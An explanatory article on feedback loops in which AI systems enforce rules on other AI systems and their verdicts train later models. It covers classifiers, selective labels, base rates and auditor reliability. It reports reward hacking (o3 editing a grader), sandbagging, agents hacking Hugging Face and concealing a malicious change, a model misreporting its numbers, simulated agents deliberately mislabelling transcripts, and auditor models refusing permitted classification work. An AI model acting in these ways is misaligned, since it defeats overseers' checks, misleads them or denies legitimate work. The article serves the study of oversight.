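# Feedback loops in which AI enforces the rules on AI and enforcement records train later systems

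## The three links and what closes the loop

In an AI enforcement loop, AI systems check whether other AI systems follow written rules, and the results of those checks become training material for later AI systems. Companies that run chatbots have reason to build one because they have far more conversations than people to read them, and an automated checker needs examples to learn from. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, for instance, lists conversations flagged for safety review among those the company may use to train its enforcement models. The worry is that a mistake that becomes training data can recur in many cases at once in the next version of the checker, whereas a human inspector's mistake often affects only one case.

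A standard is a written rule that an AI system must meet. It can be a law, a technical norm, a company's usage policy, or a "constitution", which is what some developers call the document that sets out how their model should behave. The governed model is the AI system the rule covers. The enforcer is another AI system that judges whether the governed model has met the standard, then flags, blocks, scores or reports its behaviour. Each judgment produces an enforcement record, which contains the case, the verdict and any appeal or human review. Retraining uses a batch of these records to adjust the next enforcer, the next governed model, or both.

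The loop has three links: a written standard governs an AI system, a second AI system checks whether the first complies, and the records of those checks are used to train later systems. Each link can exist without the next. A company that deletes its enforcement logs every month has the first two links but no loop, because it keeps no records to train on.

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, propose a design that comes close to the full loop. An automated "Inspector" checks whether an AI system complies with regulation and passes its findings to an automated "Mechanic", which repairs the system, retraining a model if necessary. The cycle repeats until the Inspector finds the system compliant. A wrong finding of compliance therefore ends the repairs too early, and a wrong finding of non-compliance triggers unnecessary ones. Marino and Lane consider a required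 human test before deployment a drawback because it would slow a process designed for speed.

### One rule through two rounds

Suppose a company forbids its health chatbot to tell a particular person what dose of a medicine to take unless a licensed clinician is involved. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes a similar rule in OpenAI's terms, which bar "tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional's involvement.

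The enforcer is a classifier, a program that labels each conversation "violation" or "compliant". In one month it checks 10,000 conversations about medicines, and the chatbot breaks the rule in 400 of them. The classifier catches 300 of these and misses the other 100, in which the chatbot gave the dose in spoonfuls or half tablets instead of milligrams. It also flags 480 of the 9,600 compliant conversations because the chatbot repeated the standard dose from a package leaflet, which the rule allows. The false-positive rate, the share of compliant conversations wrongly flagged, is 5 per cent. (Marino and Lane use "false positive" the other way round, for a wrong finding of compliance.) Because compliant conversations so heavily outnumber violations, 480 of the 780 flags are wrong, or 62 per cent.

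Reviewers read a random tenth of the flags, confirming 30 and reversing 48. They don't read the rest, so 432 leaflet quotations are still labeled "violation" in the record.

When the company retrains the classifier, the result depends a good deal on what it puts in the training set. Suppose it keeps only flagged conversations and takes its examples of compliant talk from chats about recipes and travel. The training set then contains 480 leaflet quotations, nine in ten of them marked as violations. If the new classifier treats all leaflet quotations alike, then in a second month with the same mix as the first it will flag all 1,200 of them, where the old classifier flagged 480. The false-positive rate will rise from 5 to 12.5 per cent.

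If the company instead keeps all 10,000 conversations and marks every unflagged one "compliant", the new classifier trains on 1,200 leaflet quotations, 432 of them (36 per cent) labelled "violation". A classifier set to flag anything with more than a 30 per cent chance of being a violation flags all 1,200. One set to flag whatever is more likely than not a violation flags none of them, and the old error disappears without anyone having understood it. But the training set now also includes the 100 spoonful doses, marked "compliant", so retraining teaches the classifier to pass them.

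A person could have caught the leaflet error at several points. Whoever drafted the rule could have written the exemption for leaflet text into the classifier's instructions. The reviewers reversed 48 of 78 flags, which was reason enough to search the record for other mistaken flags. Testing the classifier on conversations that pharmacists had labelled and the company had kept out of training would have shown the jump to 12.5 per cent before release.

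The spoonful doses are harder, because nobody reads unflagged conversations. This is the problem of selective labels, where the true answer is known only for the cases that an earlier decision singled out. Appeals do not help, because people do not appeal when they have not been flagged. An outside report would help, meaning evidence of a violation or an error that reaches the record without the enforcer having chosen to check that case, such as a complaint from a poison-control centre.

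The company may also train the chatbot itself on the record. The chatbot then stops quoting leaflets, the wrong flags fall to nearly zero, and the monthly figures improve. A parent who asks for the printed maximum dose of a common painkiller gets a refusal, which breaks no rule and so does not appear in the record.

The standard can also change. According to *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), the rules, the content and the judging systems in content moderation all change in response to one another. If the health company rewrites its rule in the spring, a classifier trained on verdicts from the winter will keep applying the old rule.

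### Closed, open, reinforcing, damping

From here on, a closed loop is one in which enforcement records train the next enforcer or governed model with little information from outside. Closure is a matter of degree, and it differs from the more common question of whether a person is present. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sort self-improving systems by who validates each change: a person reviews every change, a person audits the results of an automatic signal, or no person reviews anything. They call only the last group closed. The health company would fall in the middle group, since it has reviewers. But its reviewers see only what the classifier shows them, so for the spoonful doses the loop is as closed as it would be without reviewers.

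*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a more open arrangement, in which an enforcer learns from the decisions of a named responsible person. Over time, the enforcer may refuse an AI agent's action, narrow it or demand further approval, as that person would have done, but the power to approve stays with the person. The labels therefore come from human judgment. The enforcer could still repeat wrong refusals without a person checking them.

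In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) draw AI development as a graph, with models and datasets as points and dependencies as arrows. They suggest that a cycle in the graph can create a feedback loop, and that outside information may dampen the loop when many arrows enter from elsewhere. They also propose a way to measure this.

Engineers call feedback reinforcing, or positive, when it amplifies the effect of an input on the output, and balancing, damping or negative when it weakens that effect. These terms don't mean that the effect is good or bad. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a medical example of each. In the reinforcing example, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies, which confirms the prediction. In the balancing example, a model predicts that a patient will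 soon be back in hospital, the hospital arranges follow-up care, and the patient stays well. In the invented case, training on flagged conversations reinforced the leaflet error, while training on all conversations damped it, with the same classifier and reviewers.

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) give the fullest account of such loops in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. The paper covers automated decisions about people in lending, hiring, policing and recommendation, which involve comparable loops, but it doesn't cover AI enforcement itself. It treats a decision system as a chain in which the system draws an individual from a population, measures some features, predicts an outcome and decides. The chain ends there in an open-loop system, but in a closed-loop system the decision feeds back into an earlier stage. The paper names five types of feedback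 loop, according to which stage the decision affects. The right-hand column below applies these types to the medical case.

| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example from Pagan and colleagues | In the medical-advice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up next time | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | People who meet refusals stop asking about medicines |
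| Individual | The individual's real traits | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinion | The retrained chatbot stops quoting leaflets |
| Feature | Only the measured traits | A repaid loan raises a credit score | The chatbot gives the same doses in words the classifier does not recognise |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender learns about repayment only from people it lent to | Only flagged conversations enter the training set |
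| Outcome | The result that the system later records | A high interest rate makes default more likely | The verdict itself becomes the recorded answer |

Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when those subject to the decisions react strategically, such as applicants who open extra credit lines to look creditworthy. The chatbot's change of wording would be the nearest equivalent, though training that rewards the absence of flags is enough to produce it without any strategy.

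The enforcement loop mainly combines the ML model type with the individual type, because the enforcer's flags both select its successor's training data and reshape the model being judged. Sampling and feature effects can also contribute. The outcome type fits only loosely, because a default is an event that the bank observes, even if its own interest rate helped cause it, while a "violation" in an enforcement record may be only the enforcer's output. This difference also weakens an exemption in the classification, since Pagan and colleagues find no ML model loop where every case enters the data regardless of the decision. The health company met that condition by keeping all 10,000 conversations, but the spoonful doses still went in with the wrong label because the label came from the enforcer.

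None of this means that errors must grow. In a simulated recommender system, Pagan and colleagues found that a sampling loop shrank one group of users from 504 to 89 out of 1,000, while a feature loop removed an initial bias. They care less about whether feedback is positive than about where the system settles. The leaflet error shows why, because wrong flags stop growing at 1,200, when there are no more leaflet quotations to flag, and the system is then stable even though it wrongly flags every one of them.

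Reusing verdicts can also help. In *AgentTrust* (2026), an AI judge rules on the actions of AI agents. Some of its verdicts become fixed rules, and others go into a memory for later cases once further evidence corroborates them. In a simulation that replayed a stream of actions, accuracy rose from 71 to 80 per cent on the cases that fixed rules cannot settle, but overall accuracy stayed flat.

### Three neighbours

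Recursive self-improvement is the most closely related feedback loop and the most discussed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Capability accumulates in that loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it with a ratio. Gains in research ability grow from one development cycle to the next when the ratio is above one and fade when it is below one. The leaflet errors also grew by a ratio, 2.5, but nothing became more capable. The system that Zheng, Zhang and colleagues built in *ReSI* (2026) is harder to classify. Safety failures found in one round train the next version of the model, while the evaluation procedure stays fixed. The system improves itself, and it is also half of an enforcement loop. Because the judge is never trained on its own verdicts, its errors can pass into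 the governed model but cannot cause new errors in the judge.

Ordinary regulation of AI lacks the second and third links. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that a state task force has been looking since February 2026 for chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, and that the state sued the role-playing site Character.AI over what the task force found. People did the searching and judging, and a court will decide the case. The US drug regulator, the FDA, is harder to classify. Its language-model tool Elsa helps staff pick high-priority inspection targets, so an AI system influences where officials look. But this is still human regulation, because officials do the inspecting, the targets are not AI systems, and Elsa's models do not train on data that the industry submits. If the FDA retrained Elsa on inspection results, it would have an ML model loop with human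 inspectors inside it.

The third neighbour is model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines as the decline of generative models as more and more of their training data comes from earlier models. A standard remedy is to keep enough real data in the mix. More real conversations would not have helped in the medical case, where every conversation was real and only the verdicts were wrong. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that model outputs can return to a dataset as annotations as well as observations, which blurs the boundary between model collapse and the enforcement loop. If the health company's reviewers pasted each flagged conversation into a chatbot and copied down its answer, the labels would be both synthetic data and enforcement records that only appear to come from people. *Lessons from complex systems science for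 AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) lists this kind of outsourcing among the possible sources of feedback.

### A warning and three claims

Kolt and colleagues also worry about the enforcement loop itself. They write that as AI models increasingly evaluate the safety of other AI models or assist in safety research, new feedback loops could arise and lead to "rapid and potentially dangerous self-reinforcing processes", especially where systems are interconnected. They base this possibility on an analogy with other complex systems, without measurements, and think it is probably impossible to forecast the precise form such interactions would take. They still argue that automated oversight may become necessary despite its risks, because human oversight may not keep up with the number of systems and settings involved.

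Such a general warning is hard to test, but it can be broken into claims that evidence could count against. One is that a closed loop amplifies errors, meaning that an enforcer's mistakes grow from round to round instead of holding steady or fading. Adding a second AI checker would offer little protection if its errors were correlated with the enforcer's, meaning that the two made the same mistakes more often than their separate accuracies would predict.

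Another claim is that the loop entrenches incumbents, the firms already large in a market when a standard or an enforcement system is set up. Because they hold the most enforcement records, they could train better enforcers than a newcomer. The claim fails if a newcomer can buy, borrow or do without such records.

Last, the loop makes human correction slower. The correction lag measures this as the time from an enforcement error to its removal from the decision, the rule and every model trained on it. A reviewer at the health company can reverse one flag in a minute, but to get the leaflet error out of the classifier and the chatbot, someone has to notice that the 48 reversals had a common cause, and then both systems have to be retrained.

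## How AI systems apply written rules to other AI systems

Before an AI system can enforce a written rule, someone has to turn the rule into examples or instructions that a model can apply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for the narrow subject of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Once the rule is written, a language model generates most of the examples used to train the classifier that enforces it, so people do little of the labelling.

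### From a text to a classifier

Sharma and colleagues put two classifiers around a chatbot. One screens the user's messages, and the other screens the chatbot's answer as it is being written and can cut it off. Both are based on what the researchers call a constitution, which lists permitted and restricted kinds of content. It is narrower than the constitutions that describe how a whole model should behave. In the version for chemical weapons, permitted content includes explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, while restricted content includes how to acquire or purify restricted chemicals.

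A language model then writes queries for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. An ordinary chatbot would refuse much of this work, so the researchers use a "helpful-only" model, which has not had the usual training to avoid harm. It still produces some refusals, and another prompted model filters them out because refusals labeled as harmful answers would teach the classifier to treat refusing as harmful. Each example takes its label from the category it was written for. Translating and paraphrasing the examples produces more of them with the same meaning.

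The researchers also add pools of harmless queries and answers, collected from outside contractors rather than customers' conversations. The classifiers as published therefore have the first two links of the enforcement loop but not the third.

The next step is fine-tuning, which trains a general language model further on these examples to make it a specialist. Sharma and colleagues first tried classifiers that used only written instructions, then switched to fine-tuned ones because these can cost much less to run and because new training data can fix weaknesses found later.

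The output classifier has the harder job because it has to judge an answer before reading all of it. It trains on complete answers, each with a label *y* that is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. After every token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates the probability *p* that the whole answer is harmful. The penalty for each estimate is −log *p* when *y* is 1 and −log(1 − *p*) when *y* is 0, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce the sum of these penalties over all tokens, plus a weighted term for ordinary next-token prediction. Even the innocent first sentence of a harmful answer therefore counts as harmful, which makes sense if the aim is to stop such answers early.

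The system stops an answer at the first token where the estimate *p* crosses a threshold. A compliant answer therefore has to stay under the threshold at every token, and a long answer has more chances than a short one to cross it by accident.

In automated tests, a chatbot with these classifiers refused over 95 per cent of attempts to get round its safeguards, against 14 per cent without them. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the chatbot by 23.7 per cent. They also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 38 in every 10,000 requests. Very few ordinary users want help with chemical weapons, so most of these extra refusals were probably mistakes.

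The company Astroware AI and the Karunya Institute of Technology and Sciences in India released an open version of the method in July 2026. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two small classifiers that anyone can download. They cover many more subjects than Anthropic's classifiers, with a constitution of 46 policies (29 harmful and 17 harmless) divided into 2,940 subcategories. Earlier open classifiers typically had between 9 and 14 categories. The dataset, including evaluation and test data, contains about 1.26 million prompts in 46 languages. Each language appears in both harmful and harmless prompts so that the classifier does not learn to treat the language itself as suspicious.

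The main addition is a harmless counterpart for every harmful subcategory, which keeps the topic and the alarming vocabulary and changes only the intent or the framing. For example, the counterpart to a request for a fraudulent email might be a question from someone who trains office staff to recognise such emails. A separate set of everyday harmless prompts guards against false alarms on topics unrelated to any policy. The developers also imitate the style of real users' prompts, because prompts that language models write freely tend to be clean and uniform, and a classifier can appear more accurate on them than it will be in use.

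On average across seven public benchmarks, the smaller classifier wrongly flags 4.3 per cent of harmless prompts and misses 9.5 per cent of harmful ones. This first release checks only users' prompts, so it applies rules to the people or programs that send requests to a model. Only an output classifier like Anthropic's checks the behaviour of the governed model. Text reaches the classifier in the same way in both cases.

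### Where the drafter's choices enter

Sharma and colleagues write that anyone can understand a classifier's intended behaviour by reading the constitution. This is an advantage over a classifier trained on thousands of moderators' unexplained decisions. But the classifier's actual boundary also depends on choices people make at other steps.

The list of permitted content matters as much as the list of restricted content, and Sharma and colleagues found it essential for limiting unnecessary refusals. If the health company's drafter had listed "quoting a package leaflet" as permitted, the generating model would have written many such quotations labelled "compliant". When the drafter forgets a kind of case, the training data may contain no examples of it, either permitted or restricted. The classifier then treats that case like whatever it most resembles, so it treats a leaflet quotation like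 a personal dose.

To create HaloGuard's twin prompts, the developers had to decide which reasons for asking about a dangerous subject are good ones. They chose educational, journalistic, defensive and clinical framings. The intent behind each training prompt is known because the model that generated it was instructed to write it with that intent. In use, the classifier has only the prompt's wording, so it applies the rule about intent to how people describe their intent.

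Some rules for AI agents are also hard to enforce because they depend on intent. One example is a rule against sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. *Misalignment classifiers* points out that one agent may fail a test of dangerous capabilities by mistake while another fails it on purpose, and the record of their actions does not show which is which. An enforcer that reads only the record can at best look for signs that usually accompany intent.

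The constitution does not specify the threshold for blocking. Lowering it catches more violations but also flags more compliant cases, so whoever sets it decides how cautious the rule is in practice. The measured miss rate also depends on the choice of benchmark. HaloGuard's developers re-examined the harmful prompts it had apparently missed and concluded that most were harmless prompts mislabelled in the benchmark. They may well be right, since a benchmark reflects the policy of whoever labelled it. The miss rate of 9.5 per cent therefore partly measures disagreement between two sets of rule-writers, which in this case the classifier's own developers settled.

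### Rules that stay in words

Developers can also skip the training and give a general-purpose model the rule as written instructions and the case to judge. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes how one team wrote such instructions. The researchers gave Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, a plain description of each kind of misbehaviour, some annotated examples, and finished rubrics for other behaviours. Fable drafted a rubric with a definition, a procedure for deciding, worked examples, and a verdict format that included a way to mark a "tough call". The researchers then rewrote it by hand where necessary.

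The researchers tried the rubrics on 100 randomly chosen runs and revised them after spot-checking the cases flagged as severe. They then had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sceptically recheck the severe flags. Both checks can catch false alarms, but not violations the first model missed. The researchers could find those only through a small set of transcripts they had labelled by hand.

Some judges give a score instead of a yes or no. Under Anthropic's constitution, its Claude models should behave consistently whether or not they think they are being tested, and the company's automated audits measure something close to this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card, the document Anthropic published about its model Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that evidence from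 inside the model connects its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, against 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5.

cheema objects that the wording leaves it unclear how common this awareness is, and that the score gives neither the size nor the direction of the change in behaviour. The cut-off adds a further difficulty. The rubric counts only a "substantive choice", and a judge that reads the phrase a little more broadly will move transcripts from 5 to 6 and raise the percentage, even if the model behaves exactly as before.

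### Who enforces with AI

The best-documented AI enforcers belong to AI companies. A company that wants to stop harmful answers has to judge many answers a day, each within moments, which people cannot do. Companies also use AI judges for slower work, such as the audits of Mythos 5.2.

Public regulators have taken up AI for similar reasons of scale, but mainly to police firms. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi (2026), chief executive of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, drawing on a billion rows of data a day. According to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026), the FCA will soon take over the anti-money-laundering supervision of about 60,000 more businesses, in addition to the roughly 35,500 firms whose conduct it already regulates. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog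 Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* reports that by October the FCA was considering AI agents that would help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, while human specialists would keep the difficult judgments.

The chairman of another regulator, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, has said that his agency is building AI to police markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. In early December, Davis (2026) reported in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that agencies were using AI to monitor exposures and communication.

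In these cases the rules bind financial firms, and none of the regulators is known to use AI to judge whether an AI system follows a rule. The distinction between checking firms and checking AI systems could become less clear in financial markets. Rathi expects AI agents to help trade and manage liquidity, and an alert about a suspicious trade might then concern an AI agent's action, even though the firm would be responsible for it.

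The European Commission can judge AI models themselves. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to general-purpose models for evaluation, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, which sets out these powers, the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit that small has an obvious reason to use AI evaluators, but Wilson Sonsini's account does not mention any.

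The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, explains in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* that it increasingly studies the logs of what agents did during a test as well as whether they succeeded. These logs are closer to the records that an AI enforcer would read, but the institute is not a regulator and its findings are not verdicts on compliance.

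Outside investigators are the remaining group, and one investigation in 2026 shows how quickly they can come to depend on AI.

### An investigation that people could not read

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on the hack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI trying to establish what the agents had done. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

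The three investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed sub-agents. The work used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but a single message or line of reasoning meant little without a lot of context, and they had to defer substantially to the AI analysts.

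Some of the analysts' errors were ordinary. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

The analysts also often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which was a less obvious problem. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face with an innocuous description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, and it replied that the first might have overstated the concern, since the other agents had approved the change. An enforcer with this habit could review a real violation, describe every event in it, and still record it as compliant.

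METR found no case of an AI analyst lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed one. It believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but says nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. The realistic alternative was therefore for people to read a small part of the transcripts.

*How good are slop-vestigators* tested AI investigators on another case, in which a group of agents had used an obscure German wiki as a message board, and scored them against a rubric of findings. The best models covered up to 51 per cent of the findings, and models did better with more time. That is a useful start for an investigator who will read further, but an enforcement record based only on the AI's reading would leave out about half the findings.

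### How much AI auditors catch

The Hugging Face investigation had no answer key, so nobody can tell how many violations the analysts overlooked. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) measured how reliable AI auditors were on transcripts with known labels.

The transcripts came from METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection of 10,919 records of AI agents working on software and research tasks. The dataset labels behaviours such as reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score instead of doing the task. METR searched existing transcripts for suspicious scores and keywords, with some help from automated classification, and people reviewed every example of reward hacking before it was added.

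METR looked for natural examples of sandbagging and found none, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways. The model kept mentioning these instructions in its written reasoning, which would have revealed the sandbagging, so METR had another model edit the mentions out.

Hall and Thompson reran METR's tests with two of the original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They compared how much misbehaviour each auditor caught when it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of compliant transcripts. A fair comparison requires a fixed false-positive rate because an auditor that flagged everything would catch every violation. At the 5 per cent rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 per cent of the sandbagging.

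In one transcript that every auditor judged correctly, OpenAI's o3 model had to write a program for a contest problem. It discovered that it shared a software library with the grader and edited the scoring function so that any answer would pass. This kind of cheating leaves evidence in the code, but sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, may not. METR found in 2025 that auditors needed to see an agent's reasoning to detect sandbagging well.

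The figure for sandbagging is probably too high. METR warns that its prompted examples are often obvious and that a real agent might be more subtle. It adds that some sandbagging may be impossible to detect from a transcript.

Hall and Thompson also tried to use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 as auditors, but both models refused to classify the logs. The researchers suspect that different wording would have worked, but they kept the original prompt so that their results would stay comparable with METR's. At OpenAI, classifiers meant to prevent cyberattacks initially hindered METR's analysts. OpenAI then gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol without those classifiers, which METR calls crucial to its work. Safeguards that keep a model away from dangerous material can also prevent it from auditing that material, and outside auditors may need the developer's help to get past them.

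Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether an auditor is lenient towards models from its own developer. They find the auditors they tested extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is on average. But they don't consider these auditors feasible when it is very important to catch nearly every case, because they would raise too many false alarms.

### When most flags are wrong

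Even with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, most of an enforcer's flags can be wrong if the base rate, the share of all cases that are violations, is low. Suppose an enforcer checks 10,000 cases and 1 per cent of them, or 100, are violations. It catches 80 per cent of the violations, so 80 of its flags are correct. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 compliant cases, or 495. About 14 per cent of its 575 flags are therefore correct.

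The share of flags that are correct is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of violations caught and *f* is the false-positive rate. The table keeps *s* at 80 per cent and *f* at 5 per cent and changes only the base rate.

| Violations per 10,000 cases | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% |
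| 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10 | 8 | about 500 | under 2% |

Only 38 per cent of the health company's flags were correct because its chatbot broke the rule in only 4 per cent of conversations. A larger share of the flags would be wrong if the company made the chatbot break the rule less often without changing the classifier. If the chatbot broke the rule in 1 per cent of conversations, the classifier's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8 per cent for half the flags to be correct.

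Test sets tend to make an enforcer's flags look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use, because researchers fill the sets with the behaviour they want to study. In METR's collection, people reviewed 2,690 transcripts, and 1,676 of these showed some behaviour of interest. An enforcer that caught 80 per cent of those and flagged 5 per cent of the rest would be right in 96 per cent of its flags. METR warns against treating the frequency of labels in the collection as a base rate.

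The same arithmetic explains why Hall and Thompson are more hopeful about averages. Someone who knows *s* and *f* can calculate the base rate from the share of cases flagged, which is 5.75 per cent in this example. Subtracting 5 per cent and dividing by the difference between 80 and 5 per cent gives exactly 1 per cent, even though most of the individual flags are wrong. But this needs an accurate value for *f*. If the true false-positive rate were 4.5 per cent and the investigator still assumed 5, the estimate would be about 0.3 per cent, a third of the real figure. The method therefore works much better for common misbehaviour than for rare.

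Wrong flags do more damage once they become training labels. If a company stores the 575 flagged cases as examples of violations, 86 per cent of those examples are wrong. The 9,425 unflagged cases include only 20 violations. Overall accuracy is about 95 per cent, but nearly all the errors are in the class that the next enforcer most needs to learn. It would learn what a violation is mainly from compliant cases that looked suspicious.

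These mistakes are unintentional, but Anthropic has also reported simulations in which AI agents deliberately mislabelled transcripts to shape later outcomes. It describes the simulations as early warning signs, not real incidents, but they are a reason to check an AI's verdicts before training on them, even when its measured error rates are low.

Human review can make mistaken flags useful. If people read all 575 flags and judge every one correctly, the company gets 80 violations and 495 compliant cases that resemble violations. HaloGuard's developers had to invent such compliant cases, but these come from real use.

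Reviewers make mistakes too, and the low base rate of violations affects their results as well. Suppose they judge each flag correctly nine times out of ten. They confirm 72 of the 80 real violations, but also about 50 of the 495 false alarms, so roughly 40 per cent of the confirmed violations are still wrong, compared with 86 per cent of the original flags. Reviewers must read about seven flagged cases for every real violation, which is manageable with short conversations but not with transcripts that run to millions of tokens.

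A hurried reviewer may also wrongly trust the model being graded over the grader. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming runs that an automated grader had flagged as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2. The model's account of its work sounded so honest that the grader seemed to have a bug. A closer look showed that the grader was right, because the numbers Fable reported using differed slightly but materially from those in its code. If the review had stopped at the first reading, correct flags would have been recorded as false alarms.

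Even if reviewers judge every flagged case correctly, the 20 missed violations, about one in 470 of the unflagged cases, stay in the record as compliant.

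## Enforcement records as training data

Once a company has stored its enforcer's verdicts, it can use them to retrain the enforcer, train the governed model, filter the data for a new model, or rewrite the standard. Each use passes on the record's errors and its many omissions.

### What the record contains

An ideal enforcement record would include the case, the verdict, any review, the wording of the rule at the time, and the enforcer's score and reason. Published records contain far less. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish counts of their moderation decisions, and OpenAI sorts its counts by type of violation, method of detection and kind of restriction. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains where these counts can mislead. If a user reports content under one category and reviewers find that it violates another,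 OpenAI acts on the reviewers' category but lists the report under the user's category in its table of reports. That table also includes content that reviewers found broke no rule. One piece of content can produce several recorded actions, and OpenAI counts a warning as a suspension of service.

Internal logs presumably contain more detail than these counts, but anyone who trains a model on them still needs to know what each label meant to the people who entered it.

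Enforcement records can easily omit the reason for a verdict. A reviewer who can see an account's history may recognise a harmless-looking message as part of a fraud. If the log keeps only the message and the verdict, a classifier trained on it learns that such messages break the rules. Anthropic separates flagged content from the user's ID before training its safety models on it, according to the copy of its privacy policy kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. This protects the user's privacy but may also remove the history that explained the verdict.

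### "Was flagged" and "broke the rule"

The record also lacks the true answer for most cases, which is the problem of selective labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses this, in slightly different letters, as *Y* = *Z* × *T*, where *T* is the true answer, *Z* is 1 if someone observed it and 0 otherwise, and *Y* is what goes into the data.

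For the health company, let *T* be 1 when the chatbot broke the rule and *Z* be 1 when a reviewer read the conversation. *Y* is then 0 both for conversations that a reviewer read and found compliant and for all conversations that nobody read, including the 100 with doses in spoonfuls and half tablets. Unless the company also stores *Z*, these two groups look the same in the record.

The enforcer's flag is another quantity, a guess at *T* that exists for every case, whether or not anyone checks it. In the company's first month, the classifier flagged 7.8 per cent of conversations, reviewers confirmed violations in 0.3 per cent, and the chatbot actually broke the rule in 4 per cent. A careless writer could report any of these figures as the violation rate.

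The company can easily close part of the gap. Reviewers read a random tenth of the flags and confirmed 30 violations, so multiplying by ten gives 300, the correct number among flagged conversations. The company cannot do the same for unflagged conversations, because nobody read any. A random sample of 500 would probably turn up about five violations.

Statistical corrections for selective labels usually require that every kind of case has some chance of being checked. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because cases that look obvious to the person deciding never enter the labelled data. In an enforcement record, the missing cases are those the classifier confidently passes.

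Many corrections also assume that, among cases that look alike in the record, which ones get checked is unrelated to the true answer. A judge who sees information that isn't in the case file can violate this assumption. Reviewers would also violate it if they chose which flags to read using account histories that the log omitted.

The standard example of selective labels comes from the courts. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains that a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear for trial only if a judge releases that defendant first. A company enforcing rules on a chatbot is better placed, because someone can read an unflagged conversation months later if the company still has it.

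Retention rules can make that less likely. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company normally removes a conversation from its storage within 30 days after a consumer deletes it. If the automated safety systems flag a conversation as a violation, Anthropic keeps it for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. It keeps flagged conversations and scores from organisations' accounts for the same periods. A missed violation can therefore disappear within a month, while a false alarm stays available for training much longer. After two years the company may have a score but no conversation, so nobody can check whether the score was right.

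### Retraining the enforcer

To retrain a classifier, a company adds new labelled cases to the training set and repeats the fine-tuning. The two most important choices are which cases to add and whether people or the old classifier label them.

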